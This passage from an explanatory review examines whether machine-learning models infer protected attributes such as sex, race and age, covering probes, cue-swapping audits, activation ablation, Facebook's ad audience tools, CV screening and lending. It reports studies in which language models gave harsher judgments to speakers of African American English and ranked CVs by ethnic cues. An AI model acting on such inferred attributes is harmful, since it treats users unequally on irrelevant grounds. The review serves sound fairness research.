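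This evidence is only visual. Butvinik and colleagues report no probe for age and no baseline, so it is unclear how accurately anyone could read age from the embeddings or whether a simple count of payments would predict it as well. The payments also involve business entities, and the paper does not define "customer age", which might mean the age of a person or of an account.

In *LATTE*, Fadeev, Mollaev and colleagues (2025) provide the missing comparison for Russian bank clients. They trained embeddings on card transactions, then trained a classifier to predict sex in a dataset of 15,000 clients and age group in another of 50,000. LATTE starts with a CoLES embedding. A language model writes a short description of each client's spending from summary statistics, and further training moves the transaction embedding closer to an embedding of that description. The full version joins the two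 embeddings.

| Input to the classifier | Sex (AUC) | Age group (accuracy) |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-made aggregates | 0.877 | 0.629 |
| CoLES | 0.882 | 0.644 |
| LATTE, transaction embedding only | 0.891 | 0.657 |
| LATTE, full version | 0.900 | 0.665 |

The aggregates are ordinary summaries, such as the average amount and how often each spending category appears. LATTE's AUC for sex is only 0.023 higher than this baseline. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, so the aggregates alone account for 94% of LATTE's advantage over guessing. LATTE closes 19% of the gap between the aggregates and a perfect AUC of 1. The highest achievable AUC is probably lower than 1, because some people's spending may not reveal their sex, and LATTE would then have closed a larger share of the gap. But part of LATTE's gain comes from summary statistics that Fadeev and colleagues attached to the text embedding. The transaction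 embedding by itself adds 0.014.

A bank that did not use embeddings would therefore still have features that reveal sex almost as well. Fraud detection results from Butvinik and colleagues suggest a similar overlap between embeddings and hand-made features. Their classifier had an AUC of 0.9245 with 30 hand-made features and 0.9205 when the embedding was added.

Developers also have a reason to prefer embeddings that reveal age and sex, because predicting these attributes is a standard test of embedding quality. *Embedding-Aware Feature Discovery* (2026) uses both as benchmarks and adds a private bank dataset with millions of users, on which a model must predict age group, sex and a financial outcome a year ahead. An embedding that scores well on such tests may later become an input to a credit model. None of these studies tests whether the credit model would then use the information about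 sex.

### Whether chatbots form a picture of the user

A chatbot might infer things about a user and adapt its answers to them without saying so. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for such inferences in Llama-2-Chat-13B by training linear probes to predict a user's age, sex, education and socioeconomic status from the model's activations. "Reading" probes used the activations after an added prompt about the user. "Control" probes used the activations at the end of the user's own message, and the researchers also used these probes to steer the model's answers.

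The probes were up to 98% accurate, which seemed to show that the model represents its user internally. In October 2026, Garg calculated a baseline for each attribute by training a classifier only on counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters from the same conversations.

| Attribute | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording alone (95% interval) | Always guessing the largest group |
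|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.25 |
| Sex | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.50 |
| Education | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.33 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.33 |

Every reading probe falls within the margin of error of the floor, and every control probe scores below it. This is because GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat wrote the conversations while playing users with assigned attributes, so the wording reveals the attribute by design. The floor, which is the accuracy of a word-count classifier given only the user's side of the conversation, was 0.91 to 0.98. When Garg trained the classifier on conversations by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those by Llama-2-Chat, accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90. This suggests that the classifier had partly learned how GPT-3.5 writes when it plays a woman or a teenager, rather than the attribute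 itself.

These results remove the support for the claim that models represent the user internally, but they do not show that no such representation exists. Word counts alone scored so high that even a model with a perfect representation of the user could have beaten them by only 0.02 to 0.08. Garg notes that a proper test would need conversations whose wording does not signal the attribute.

The steering results are better evidence for Chen and colleagues' view. When they pushed the model's activations in a control probe's direction, its answers changed to suit a different kind of user. The wording of the conversation stayed the same, so it cannot explain the change. But the push was artificial, and the results do not establish that the model produces such a push by itself in normal use.

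Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced how a model infers a user's gender, neuron by neuron. In their prompts for Llama 3.1 8B, a user mentions a preference, such as lifting heavy weights at the gym, and asks for an imaginary Wikipedia biography box. The researchers wrote the start of the answer, up to the gender field, and had the model supply the next word. They then estimated how much each neuron contributed to that word. One neuron, which an automatic description links to gender markers, contributed 5.2% on average when the answer was "male" and 1.0% otherwise. Arora and colleagues call the dataset "relatively contrived", since it forces the model to name a gender. They also found that the inference has no fixed position in the text, so it is hard to detect with a probe at any one position.

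Probes do much worse on real people's conversations than on role-played ones. Neplenbroek and colleagues found that a strong model could guess little about users from one conversation. They also trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and Google's open model Gemma 3 12B, using two collections of conversations whose participants had reported their own attributes. The probes mostly beat guessing in some of the later layers, but the best F1 scores were only about 0.4 with all the groups included, and about 0.7 when the choice was between two groups of equal size. English proficiency was the easiest attribute to detect. After a single real conversation, the activations therefore seem to contain only weak information about most attributes.

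### Race in X-rays, and shortcut learning

Two studies of X-rays, though not of behavioural data, illustrate the gap between information that a model could use and information that it does use. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya and colleagues trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays. The networks achieved AUCs between 0.91 and 0.99, although medical experts cannot tell a patient's race from these images. The researchers looked for a simple explanation and found none. Body mass index predicted race with an AUC of only 0.55, and patients' diagnoses predicted it with an AUC of 0.61. The networks could still predict race from blurred and cropped images.

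In the terms of the four claims, race is recoverable from an X-ray. Gichoya and colleagues trained their networks to predict race, but a network trained to detect disease might ignore it. Such a network could also use race as an unintended feature, one that helps predict the training labels for reasons the developers didn't have in mind. Suppose that doctors at one hospital miss a disease more often in Black patients. Race then helps predict the recorded diagnosis, and the network can lower its training error by predicting a lower risk for images that look like those of Black patients. Because X-rays reveal race so clearly, the network could do this almost as well as one that was given race directly.

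Researchers call it shortcut learning when a model relies on an easy signal that works on the training data instead of the pattern its developers wanted it to learn. When Butvinik and colleagues included fixed facts about each customer in their transaction model's input, the model could match past payments with future ones by recognising the customer, without learning how payments unfold over time. They blocked this single known shortcut by removing those facts, whereas information about race in an X-ray appears to be spread across the whole image.

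Glocker and colleagues (2023), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, tested whether disease models use race as a shortcut. They concluded that keeping a model's internal features fixed and retraining only its final layer to predict race, which amounts to a probe, is not enough on its own to show this. Success would show only that the features contain information about race.

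The researchers therefore compared the models' error rates across racial groups. The rates differed, but part of the difference disappeared when the researchers resampled the test images to correct for group differences in patients' characteristics and in how common disease was. They also examined the directions in which the models' internal features varied most. In a model trained only to detect disease, these directions separated sick from healthy patients much more clearly than they separated racial groups. Both results are evidence against heavy reliance on race, but they don't rule out a smaller effect, since a model can use a direction that explains little of the overall variation in its features.

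### Changing one cue at a time

A more direct way to test whether a model uses a protected attribute is to change a cue to that attribute in the input, hold everything else constant, and compare the outputs. In *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (2024), Hofmann and colleagues gave language models, including GPT-4, texts in African American English and in Standard American English. The texts did not state the writers' race, and the models were asked to judge the writers. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials, they convicted these speakers 68.7% of the time, compared with 62.1% for speakers of Standard American English. In hypothetical murder cases, they chose the death penalty 27.7% of the time for speakers of African American English, compared with 22.8% for speakers of Standard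 American English.

The design proves that the output depends on dialect, but it is harder to establish whether it depends on race. In the shop example, switching a customer's phone type changes the prediction equally in worlds 1 and 2, so we cannot tell the two worlds apart by changing that cue alone.

If a model infers that a user is Black and acts on it, a name, a dialect and an explicit statement should all shift its answers in the same direction, though perhaps by different amounts. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 14.8 million prompts. These contained questions about whether to see a doctor, what salary to request, or whether an employer or landlord had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on race or sex. The researchers signalled race through a first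 name, African American dialect, an earlier conversation with a real Black or white user, or a label such as "User is a Black male". They tested Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo-2 7B (a fully open model) and GPT-5.2.

In eight of the nine combinations of task and model, at least one cue favoured Black users while another favoured white users, by margins too large to be chance. If the direction shown by most cues is taken as correct, an audit that used a single cue would have identified the wrong race as favoured about a third of the time. The results also depended more on the cue than on the group. The changes that a given cue produced for Black and white users had a correlation of about 0.98 across prompts, compared with about 0.66 for the changes that different cues produced for the same group.

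Tonneau and colleagues also asked each model to infer the user's race from the same prompts. The table shows how often each model answered "Black" when the prompt contained a Black cue.

| Cue | Llama 3.1 | OLMo-2 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit label | 99.4% | 65.1% | 99.3% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 0% | 9.7% |
| First name | 4.7–11.2% | about 0% | 8.6–35.6% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

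OLMo-2 never inferred from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than those of any other model. Depending on the task, its average answer to prompts in African American dialect was 8% lower to 8% higher than its answer to the same request in standard English. The model may encode race but not report it when asked, or it may respond to the grammar and vocabulary themselves. The second explanation has some support, since the prompt's reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of task and model.

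Inference does seem to matter in some cases. In seven of the nine combinations, answers differed according to the race the model inferred, even after the researchers controlled for reading difficulty and the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2's salary recommendations differed by $1,239 between users it inferred to be Black and users it inferred to be white, while the cue's intended race made no significant difference. This is still a correlation, because whatever leads a model to infer a user's race may also affect its advice in other ways.

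### When the topic is the proxy

Earlier conversations rarely led these models to name a user's race, but those conversations can still change the advice the user receives. Neplenbroek and colleagues placed 250 questions about salaries, benefits, medicine, law and politics after thousands of real conversations on other subjects, and recorded the answers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B, an open model from Alibaba. Where groups received significantly different salary recommendations, the largest gap between any two groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. In the other domains, the two groups that differed most received different answers to at most two questions in 50. The differences between individual conversations were far larger, with recommended salaries varying by as much as $20,000 from one conversation to another.

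The main reason was the topic of conversation. In one of the two collections, a statistical model of the conversations' features explained 78% of the variation in Llama's salary recommendations, and topics were the strongest predictors. Llama told users who had been discussing luxury travel to ask for higher salaries, and users who had been looking for a job to ask for lower ones. Younger users talk about job searches more often, which helps explain why they received slightly lower recommendations. Likewise, people in Europe and the Americas talk more about pets, and conversations about pets made the models more likely to recommend seeing a doctor.

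Comparing pairs of users separates the effect of topic from the effect of group. When two users discussed the same topic, Gemma's salary recommendations differed by an average of $1,483 if they were from the same group and $1,508 if they were from different groups. When the topics differed, the average gap was $1,677 within a group and $1,681 between groups. A difference in topic therefore widened the gap by about $170 to $190, and a difference in group widened it by at most $25.

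By Prince and Schwarcz's definition, this is probably not proxy discrimination on age. Mentioning a job search seems to lower the recommendation whatever the user's age, so the effect doesn't rely on the link between job hunting and age. It is still hard to defend, because a conversation about job hunting is irrelevant to what a position should pay. Topic explains only part of the differences between groups. Adding it to the statistical model reduced the influence of users' social characteristics by a median of 15%, so most of that small influence must have other sources, which could include inference of those characteristics.

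### Removing a signal while the model runs

Experimenters can also leave the input alone and change the activations. If removing the information about a group changes the output, the model was probably using something in that part of its internal state. (Other methods erase such information during training.)

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave language models hiring decisions to make, using CVs that differed in signs of race and sex and adding realistic details such as a description of the company's culture. Interview rates differed by up to 12% between groups, generally in favour of Black and female candidates, and instructions to avoid bias did not reliably help. Subtler cues, such as the college a candidate had attended, also produced a difference. They then used a simple set of artificial examples to find the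 directions in the activations that tracked race and sex, and neutralised those directions while the models ran. The differences fell below 2.5% in every case, and usually below 1%, which is good evidence that the decisions depended on the neutralised information.

Yan, Wu and Le (2026), in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, applied a similar idea to cues people drop in conversation. GPT-4o wrote 50 sets of matched dialogues. Each set kept the same topics, but one version included cues associated with a group, such as a mention of Kwanzaa or teenage slang, and another replaced them with neutral phrases. Each dialogue ended with a request for five films. Across five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, cues associated with Black people and with children always shifted the recommendations, while cues associated with white people never did.

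The researchers subtracted the activations for the neutral dialogue from those for the dialogue with cues, at the layers that earlier tests had linked to the shift. The size of this difference correlated with how much the films changed across the 50 pairs, and the highest of the many correlations was 0.87. For cues associated with white people, where the films barely changed, the correlation with the change in the films' plots never exceeded 0.34. A high correlation is partly to be expected, because a cue that alters the activations more will usually alter the output more, whatever the cue is about.

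Removing the signal is a stronger test. Yan and colleagues averaged the differences for one kind of cue into a single direction v and changed the activations h as the model wrote its answer:

h′ = h − α(v·h)v

Here v·h measures how much of the direction is present in the activations, and setting α to 1 removes exactly that amount. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction at α = 5 reduced the share of recommended films associated with the user's race by 13 percentage points when the dialogue also contained cues to age, and 9 points when it also contained cues to sex. Removing a random direction of the same size had almost no effect. Asking the model to ignore demographics usually worked less well, and on Mistral-7B it sometimes increased the shift.

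At α = 5, however, the formula leaves −4 times the original signal, which pushes the model hard in the opposite direction. A large effect at that strength shows that the direction can control the recommendations, but not how much of the original shift depended on it. The edit was also often imprecise. In 18 tests with two kinds of cue, it significantly reduced the targeted content in seven, and left the other attribute's content unchanged in only three of those. The cleanest result was in Mistral-7B, where removing the sex direction lowered the share of films associated with the user's sex by 17 percentage points and barely affected the share associated with race. In Qwen3-8B, removing the race direction also removed much of the content associated with age.

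The signal may not represent race. When a user mentions Kwanzaa, a model could recommend films on related themes without inferring anything about who the user is. Yan and colleagues accept that their design cannot distinguish a response to the topic from an inference about the user, and they do not claim that the model first identifies the user's group. They also did not check whether a probe could still detect the attribute after the edit, so the edit may have changed the recommended films while leaving the information elsewhere in the activations.

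## What happened when systems were denied the attribute

Outsiders can rarely examine or edit the internals of a company's model. But if they can use two versions of the same system, one with a protected attribute and one without, they can compare the results. Facebook offered advertisers two such versions in 2019.

### Facebook's two audience tools

An advertiser can upload a list of its customers to Facebook, which matches them to user accounts. Facebook's Lookalike Audiences tool then finds other users, at least 2.3 million in the United States, who share "common qualities" with the people on the list. In March 2018, the National Fair Housing Alliance and others sued Facebook under the Fair Housing Act. In a settlement a year later, Facebook agreed to provide a restricted version of the tool, Special Ad Audiences, for housing, job and credit advertisements. This version did not consider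 users' age, sex, relationship status, religious or political views, school, interests or ZIP code.

In *Algorithms that “Don’t See Color”*, Sapiezynski, Ghosh and colleagues (2019) drew seven lists of 10,000 people from New York voter records, ranging from all women to all men, to study sex. They used both tools to build an audience from each list, then ran the same advertisement to every audience. The advertisement was a plain link to Google's search page, because Facebook automatically detects advertisements for housing, jobs and credit and would not have allowed the unrestricted tool for one of those. Facebook reports the age and sex of the people who see each advertisement.

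With the all-female list, women made up 96.1% of the people who saw the advertisement through Lookalike Audiences and 91.2% through the restricted tool, Special Ad Audiences. With the all-male list, men made up over 99% through Lookalike Audiences and over 95% through Special Ad Audiences. For some lists, the difference between the tools was small enough to be due to chance. Special Ad Audiences also largely reproduced the age of its source lists, although its audience for the list of the oldest people was about six years younger on average than the Lookalike audience.

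Facebook does not report race, so the researchers estimated it from overlaps between audiences. They used North Carolina's voter records, which include race, to draw source lists of 10,000 Black or white voters and separate reference lists of 900,000 voters of each race. Facebook's planning tool estimates how many users an advertisement could reach in a day. If the estimate is 397,000 for an audience built from white voters and falls to 360,000 when the advertiser excludes the white reference list, the audience contains about 37,000 people from that list. If the advertisement could reach 81,000 people on the whole list, the overlap is 46%.

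| Source list | Tool | Overlap with Black voters | Overlap with white voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black voters | Lookalike | 61.0% | 16.0% |
| Black voters | Special Ad | 62.3% | 12.3% |
| White voters | Lookalike | 16.9% | 42.0% |
| White voters | Special Ad | 10.4% | 35.8% |

The restricted tool was at least as skewed as the original. When Sapiezynski and colleagues repeated the test with other random lists, the restricted tool was slightly more skewed than the original for Black source lists and no different for white ones. But most members of these audiences probably live outside North Carolina, and nobody outside Facebook can check their race. The overlaps describe only the voters whom Facebook could match.

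The lists were also deliberately extreme. If everyone on a list is a woman, and the list is otherwise a random sample of voters, sex is the main thing its members have in common. Finding similar people is then almost the same task as predicting sex. In the averaging formula, Y is whether a person belongs on the list, which depends heavily on Z. Inferring sex would improve a default model's predictions much less, so the 91.2% figure is a poor guide to how such a model would behave.

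The researchers also tested a more realistic list, a company's own staff. They generated about 12 million possible Facebook staff email addresses, of which 11,000 matched user accounts, and ran a generic job advertisement to a Special Ad audience built from those accounts. Men made up 88% of the people who saw it, compared with 54% for an audience built from random American phone numbers. Men aged 25 to 34 made up 48%, compared with 15%.

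Facebook reported at the time that 63% of its employees were men, so the audience was considerably more male than the workforce. The matched accounts may not have been typical of the staff. A tool that looks for people who behave like technology workers would also find many men without inferring anyone's sex, but the women it left out would still not see the job advertisement. The experiment covers only one employer, and Sapiezynski and colleagues do not claim that others would see a skew of this size.

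Part of the skew came from a later stage, in which Facebook chooses who within an audience sees an advertisement. A list with equal numbers of women and men produced a Lookalike audience in which about 70% of viewers were men. The content of the advertisement matters too. Among viewers in a Special Ad audience built from random users, men made up 54% for a generic job advertisement, 66% for jobs in artificial intelligence and 28% for supermarket jobs. Both tools pass through this stage, so the comparison between them is still fair, but the percentages measure the tool and the delivery system together. Sapiezynski and colleagues did not think that Facebook had broken the settlement, which restricted only the inputs. (Meta, as the company is now called, later introduced a system to balance the delivery of such advertisements.)

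In *How Facebook's Advertising Algorithms Can Discriminate By Race and Ethnicity*, Zang repeated the overlap test in January 2020 and January 2021 and added Asian and Hispanic voters. The table shows the share of matched voters in each audience who belonged to the same group as the source list.

| Source list | Lookalike, 2020 and 2021 | Special Ad, 2020 and 2021 | Share expected without skew |
|---|---|---|---|
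| Black voters | 83%, 89% | 83%, 76% | 50% |
| White voters | 73%, 71% | 83%, 81% | 50% |
| Asian voters | 51%, 68% | 44%, 36% | 33% |

By 2021, the restricted tool had almost no skew towards Asian voters, while the original had a strong one. These estimates are rough because the reference list was small and Facebook generally rounds its figures to the nearest thousand. For Hispanic voters, the restricted tool gave erratic results. An audience built from people with typically Hispanic names was 47% Hispanic in 2020 and 82% in 2021 (50% would mean no skew).

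The same restriction therefore had very different effects depending on the group. Facebook has not disclosed the remaining inputs, so the reason is unclear. Zang suggests that the tool may use data on who knows whom. In one survey, 91% of the people in white Americans' social networks were white, and 83% of those in Black Americans' networks were Black.

### Biographies and CVs without gender words

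Text presents a similar problem, because a person's sex can affect many words besides names and pronouns. Amazon's tool for screening job applicants marked down women's CVs, although it did not receive applicants' sex. It had learned from past hiring, which favoured men, and from differences in wording, such as "executed" and "captured", which men used more often.

*Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga and colleagues, 2019) measured how much removing explicit gender words helps. The researchers collected about 397,000 online biographies of people in 28 occupations and trained classifiers to predict each person's occupation from the text, as a recruiter's search tool might. The simplest classifier recognised 71% of male surgeons but only 54.5% of female ones. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons in the test data but 11.6% of those the classifier recognised, so a recruiter who relied on it would find a smaller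 share of women than the profession contains.

The researchers then deleted first names and words such as "she", "his" and "Mr" and retrained the classifiers. Overall accuracy barely changed, and the gaps between women and men shrank, though some remained very large. The classifiers still tended to miss women in male-dominated occupations and men in female-dominated ones. For the simplest classifier, the correlation between the share of women in an occupation and women's advantage in being recognised fell only from 0.85 to 0.74.

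Separate classifiers could still predict sex from the remaining text, and were correct 65.5% to 68.2% of the time in a sample with equal numbers of women and men in each occupation. The occupation classifiers may also have used this information. One of them was a neural network that assigns a weight to each word in a biography. After training on the scrubbed text, it gave more weight to the word "women" in every occupation. Some increase was inevitable, because the weights in each biography add up to one and there were fewer words to share them. Men and women may also specialise in different things within an occupation, so some of the remaining gaps may not come from inferring sex.

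Scrubbing the training data is not enough if the model is later used on unscrubbed text. When the researchers tested this network on biographies containing "she", a word scrubbed from its training biographies, it gave the word much more weight than the network trained on full text did. The network represents words by numbers learned from a much larger collection of text, so it could relate "she" to words that were in its training biographies.

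CVs reveal more about a person's sex than these biographies did. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) obtained 709,000 CVs sent to eight American IT firms, along with each applicant's self-reported sex. They paired women and men with similar degrees, experience and skills, then removed information in stages and trained a classifier to predict sex at each one.

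| Removed from the CV | Classifier | AUC for sex |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Word frequencies | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and links | Word frequencies | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| Also hobbies | Word frequencies | 0.75 |
| The same | BigBird, a language model for long documents | 0.82 |

The last two rows concern the same text, so the higher figure comes entirely from a better classifier. An employer that tested its anonymised CVs with the simpler classifier would underestimate how much they reveal. Parasurama and Sedoc also deleted thousands of the most telling words. They could reduce BigBird's AUC to about 0.70 before a second model, which predicted callbacks, became less accurate. But they did not retrain BigBird after each deletion, and a retrained version might have found other clues.

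Parasurama and Sedoc conclude that even a simple screening algorithm will learn to distinguish women from men in anonymised CVs. Their results show that an algorithm could learn to do this, but they did not test whether their own callback model did. According to the averaging formula, distinguishing women from men would improve the model's predictions only if recruiters had treated women and men with similar CVs differently.

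### Language models as writers and screeners of CVs

Many applicants now use a chatbot to write their CVs, and the chatbot can add signals that the applicant never supplied. In *Fairness Beyond Anonymization*, Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026) combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching service with 40 names, half male and half female, and had language models write a CV in German for every combination. They then removed the names and replaced gendered job titles with a common form.

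A simple classifier could still tell whether the name had been male or female, with an AUC of 0.90 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.92 for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 0.75 for Qwen3-8B. The most consistent clue was *Fachkraft*, a neutral word for a specialist, which the models used more for women. For men, GPT-4o-mini tended to write *Fachmann*. The researchers replaced that word and its feminine form with "Fach-mann/-frau", but the choice between *Fachmann* and *Fachkraft* was still visible. The classifier could barely tell whether the name was German or Turkish, with AUCs between 0.50 and 0.54.

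These CVs had identical qualifications for women and men, so the difference came only from the models' choice of words. Applicants can avoid it by leaving their name out of the prompt, but an employer that deletes the name afterwards leaves the wording unchanged. The study does not test whether any screening system would treat *Fachkraft* differently.

Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, tested language models as CV screeners. They wrote 100 CVs without names for jobs in Singapore, and made 40 versions of each that differed only in languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. When asked to identify the applicant's sex and ethnicity, the models had F1 scores above 0.9 for both. They inferred sex from hobbies and activities, and ethnicity from languages. One model's F1 score for ethnicity fell from 0.97 to 0.13 when no cues were left.

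The 18 models also favoured some versions of the CV over others. In direct comparisons with a CV that lacked these details, the best-treated group's win rate was on average 6.5 percentage points higher than the worst-treated group's. Versions suggesting a Chinese man most often ranked first, while those suggesting Indian or Malay applicants tended to rank lowest. Asking the models for a short explanation did not reliably reduce the differences and increased them for some models.

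Tan and colleagues chose stereotyped cues on purpose, so their results measure how the models can respond, not how often real applicants lose out. The cues may also have affected the results directly, rather than only by signalling ethnicity. None of the jobs required a particular language, but a screener might still value Mandarin in a country where 74% of residents are Chinese. In a separate test in which only the stated language differed, the version associated with Chinese applicants won most often in all four models tested, which could be because the language signalled ethnicity or because it was treated as a useful skill.

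### Lending without sex

In each of these cases, people removed the attribute to protect the disadvantaged group. In lending, removing it can make that group worse off. Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, used a large public dataset from Home Credit, an international lender, to simulate three kinds of law. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*, an article by one of the researchers, gives examples of each:

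- Singapore lets lenders collect data on sex and use it in their models.
- Canada and EU countries let lenders collect it but not use it in individual lending decisions.
- The United States forbids both for the kind of loan studied, which excludes mortgages.

Excluding sex from the lending model increased discrimination by nearly 2.8 times and reduced profit by about 0.25%. The researchers measured discrimination with positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who turn out to be good borrowers. If that share is higher for women than for men, the lender in effect holds women to a stricter standard.

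The INSEAD article explains how this can happen with an example about work experience; the figures here are not from the article. Suppose that among applicants with three years' experience, 4% of women and 7% of men would default. With five years, the rates are 2% and 4%. The lender approves anyone whose predicted risk is below 6%. Using a model that includes sex, the lender approves women with three years' experience and declines men with the same experience. But if women are only 20% of past borrowers with three years' experience, a model without sex predicts a risk of 0.2 × 4% + 0.8 × 7% = 6.4% for everyone in that group, and the lender declines them all. The women lose loans that they would have repaid as reliably as men with five years' experience, and the lender loses good customers.

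Kelley and colleagues attribute the harm in traditional statistical models to omitted-variable bias, which occurs in this example. They found a different cause in machine-learning models. When the data excludes sex, developers' procedures for constructing and selecting features produce a different set, and the final model treats women worse. These models still discriminated less than logistic regression did.

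A lender that is allowed to record sex but not use it in decisions can rebalance its training data. If women made up half of the borrowers in the example, the predicted risk for people with three years' experience would fall to 5.5%, and all of them would get a loan. More women would benefit, but the lender would also accept men with a 7% risk.

A lender can also predict each applicant's sex from the other data and use the prediction in place of the applicant's actual sex. This reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. The predictions were correct up to 91% of the time, though if 80% of borrowers are men, guessing "man" every time would be right 80% of the time. Kelley and colleagues describe their remedies as legally permissible, but a US lender that deliberately based decisions on predicted sex could face a claim of disparate treatment.

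In *The law of equal opportunities or unintended consequences*, Andreeva and Matuszyk (2019) studied car loans that a large European bank issued between 2003 and 2009. Women made up slightly more than a quarter of the borrowers and defaulted less often than men (1.3% compared with 1.82%). Removing sex from the type of scoring model the bank used barely changed its accuracy but lowered women's acceptance rate relative to men's. Also removing the variables associated with sex reduced accuracy significantly.

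The same approach can work with behavioural traces. *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History* (Chioda, Gertler and colleagues, 2024) used customers' transactions on a delivery app in Mexico to predict repayment. Using separate models for women and men made credit allocation fairer with little effect on predictive performance.

### When exclusion changes little, helps or harms

The effect of withholding a protected attribute depends mainly on how well the remaining data predict it and on whether including it would help or hurt the protected group.

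Excluding an attribute may change little if the other data reveal it well. In March 2011, the European Court of Justice ended an exemption that had let insurers set prices by sex. Andreeva and Matuszyk cite a 2015 study by McDonald, which found that men and women still paid different prices for car insurance because insurers could use proxies such as occupation. But removing sex would also change little where it barely helps to predict the outcome, as at the German furniture retailer, so an unchanged result doesn't prove that a model inferred the attribute.

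Leaving out a protected attribute helps a group when the model would count membership against it and can only partly infer membership from other data. The biographies are the clearest case, since the gaps narrowed with almost no loss of accuracy. Leaving the attribute out harms the group when membership would count in its favour, as with women borrowers. The same rule can have both effects, as in the lending model that Coots and colleagues trained, where leaving out race and sex worked against women and in favour of Black borrowers.

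The quality of the outcome data also matters. Ceccon and colleagues deliberately damaged the training data in seven datasets by removing members of the disadvantaged group, changing some of that group's good outcomes to bad ones, and making proxies stronger or weaker. They then tested the resulting models on undamaged data. Having too few members of a group did less harm than researchers usually assume, while false bad outcomes combined with strong proxies did far more. Excluding the protected attribute is therefore especially unreliable in hiring, where the recorded outcome is often a recruiter's opinion, which is more open to prejudice than a record of a missed loan payment. In the lending example, women's small numbers hurt them only because they default less often than men with the same experience.

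A company needs some data on the attribute to tell which of these situations it is in. Amazon discovered the fault in its CV tool because it had data on sex. Kelley and colleagues argue that firms should at least be free to collect data on protected attributes to measure discrimination, and ideally to reduce it.

In MIT Technology Review's *There's an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019), Andrew Selbst, co-author of *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, warned that letting lenders use race and sex in their models would allow bad actors to discriminate in ways that are very hard to police, and could harm transgender and nonbinary people. This objection is much stronger against using the attribute than against recording it for tests. The rules in Canada and the EU treat the two differently. A lender can discover that its model is too strict with women and rebalance its data, but it cannot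 approve a woman with three years' experience while declining a man with the same record.

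## Methods that remove the information as well as the attribute

A lender that leaves sex or race out of its model can also try to remove the information about them that its other features contain. It can drop the features that carry this information, alter them, or train the model to ignore it. Each method can leave more of the information behind than the usual checks detect.

### Dropping correlated features

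The simplest method is to measure how strongly each feature correlates with the protected attribute and drop those above a limit. Lenders often sort their variables into green, yellow and red lists, according to interviews cited in *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), but regulators have given them no concrete thresholds. Sharma works for Upstart, an American online lending marketplace.

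A limit on each feature's correlation misses combinations, such as the phone type and email provider in an earlier example, which identified the group only together. It can also miss a feature that reveals the group only at a few of its values, because correlation is an average over all customers. Sharma showed this with artificial data in which 20% of people belonged to the group. The table shows the three features most strongly linked to the group among those Sharma tested.

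| How the feature relates to the group | Largest group share at any value or range | AUC for the group | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Membership rises steadily with the feature | 95% | 0.97 | 0.65 |
| Membership jumps within a narrow range | 91% | 0.52 | 0.02 |
| One rare value, held by 1% of people, indicates membership | 92% | 0.51 | 0.19 |

Most screens would catch the first feature but could easily miss the other two. A decision tree could still separate the people in the narrow range, or those with the rare value, and score them differently.

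Dropping features also lowers accuracy. In Californian census data, Sharma found that removing education lowered the AUC of a model that predicts high incomes by about 0.01. In simulations where the dropped feature was a strong predictor, the AUC fell by 0.04 to 0.05.

### Adversarial training

Developers can instead keep every feature and train a neural network to hide the attribute. One part of the network, the encoder h, turns a person's data x into a list of numbers, and a classifier c predicts the outcome y from them. A second classifier, the adversary, tries to predict the protected attribute z from the same numbers. The two sides have opposing objectives:

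Adversary: minimise L(adv(h(x)), z)

Encoder and classifier: minimise L(c(h(x)), y) − λ·L(adv(h(x)), z)

L measures prediction error. Training adjusts the encoder to lower the error of the outcome predictions and raise the adversary's error, and λ sets the weight on the second goal. If the adversary does no better than chance after training, the encoder's output appears to contain no information about the attribute.

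Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, tested whether adversarial training had removed the demographic information. They trained networks on tweets to predict either the sentiment of a deleted emoji or whether the tweet had mentioned another user. Each demographic group wrote half of the tweets, so random guessing would identify the writer's group 50% of the time. After adversarial training, the adversary's accuracy was within four percentage points of that. They then froze the encoder and trained a new classifier, with the same design as the adversary, on its output.

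| Task | Attribute | New classifier, no adversarial training | New classifier, after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Race | 64.5% | 56.0% |
| Mentions | Race | 71.5% | 63.1% |
| Mentions | Sex | 60.1% | 58.5% |
| Mentions | Age | 59.4% | 57.3% |

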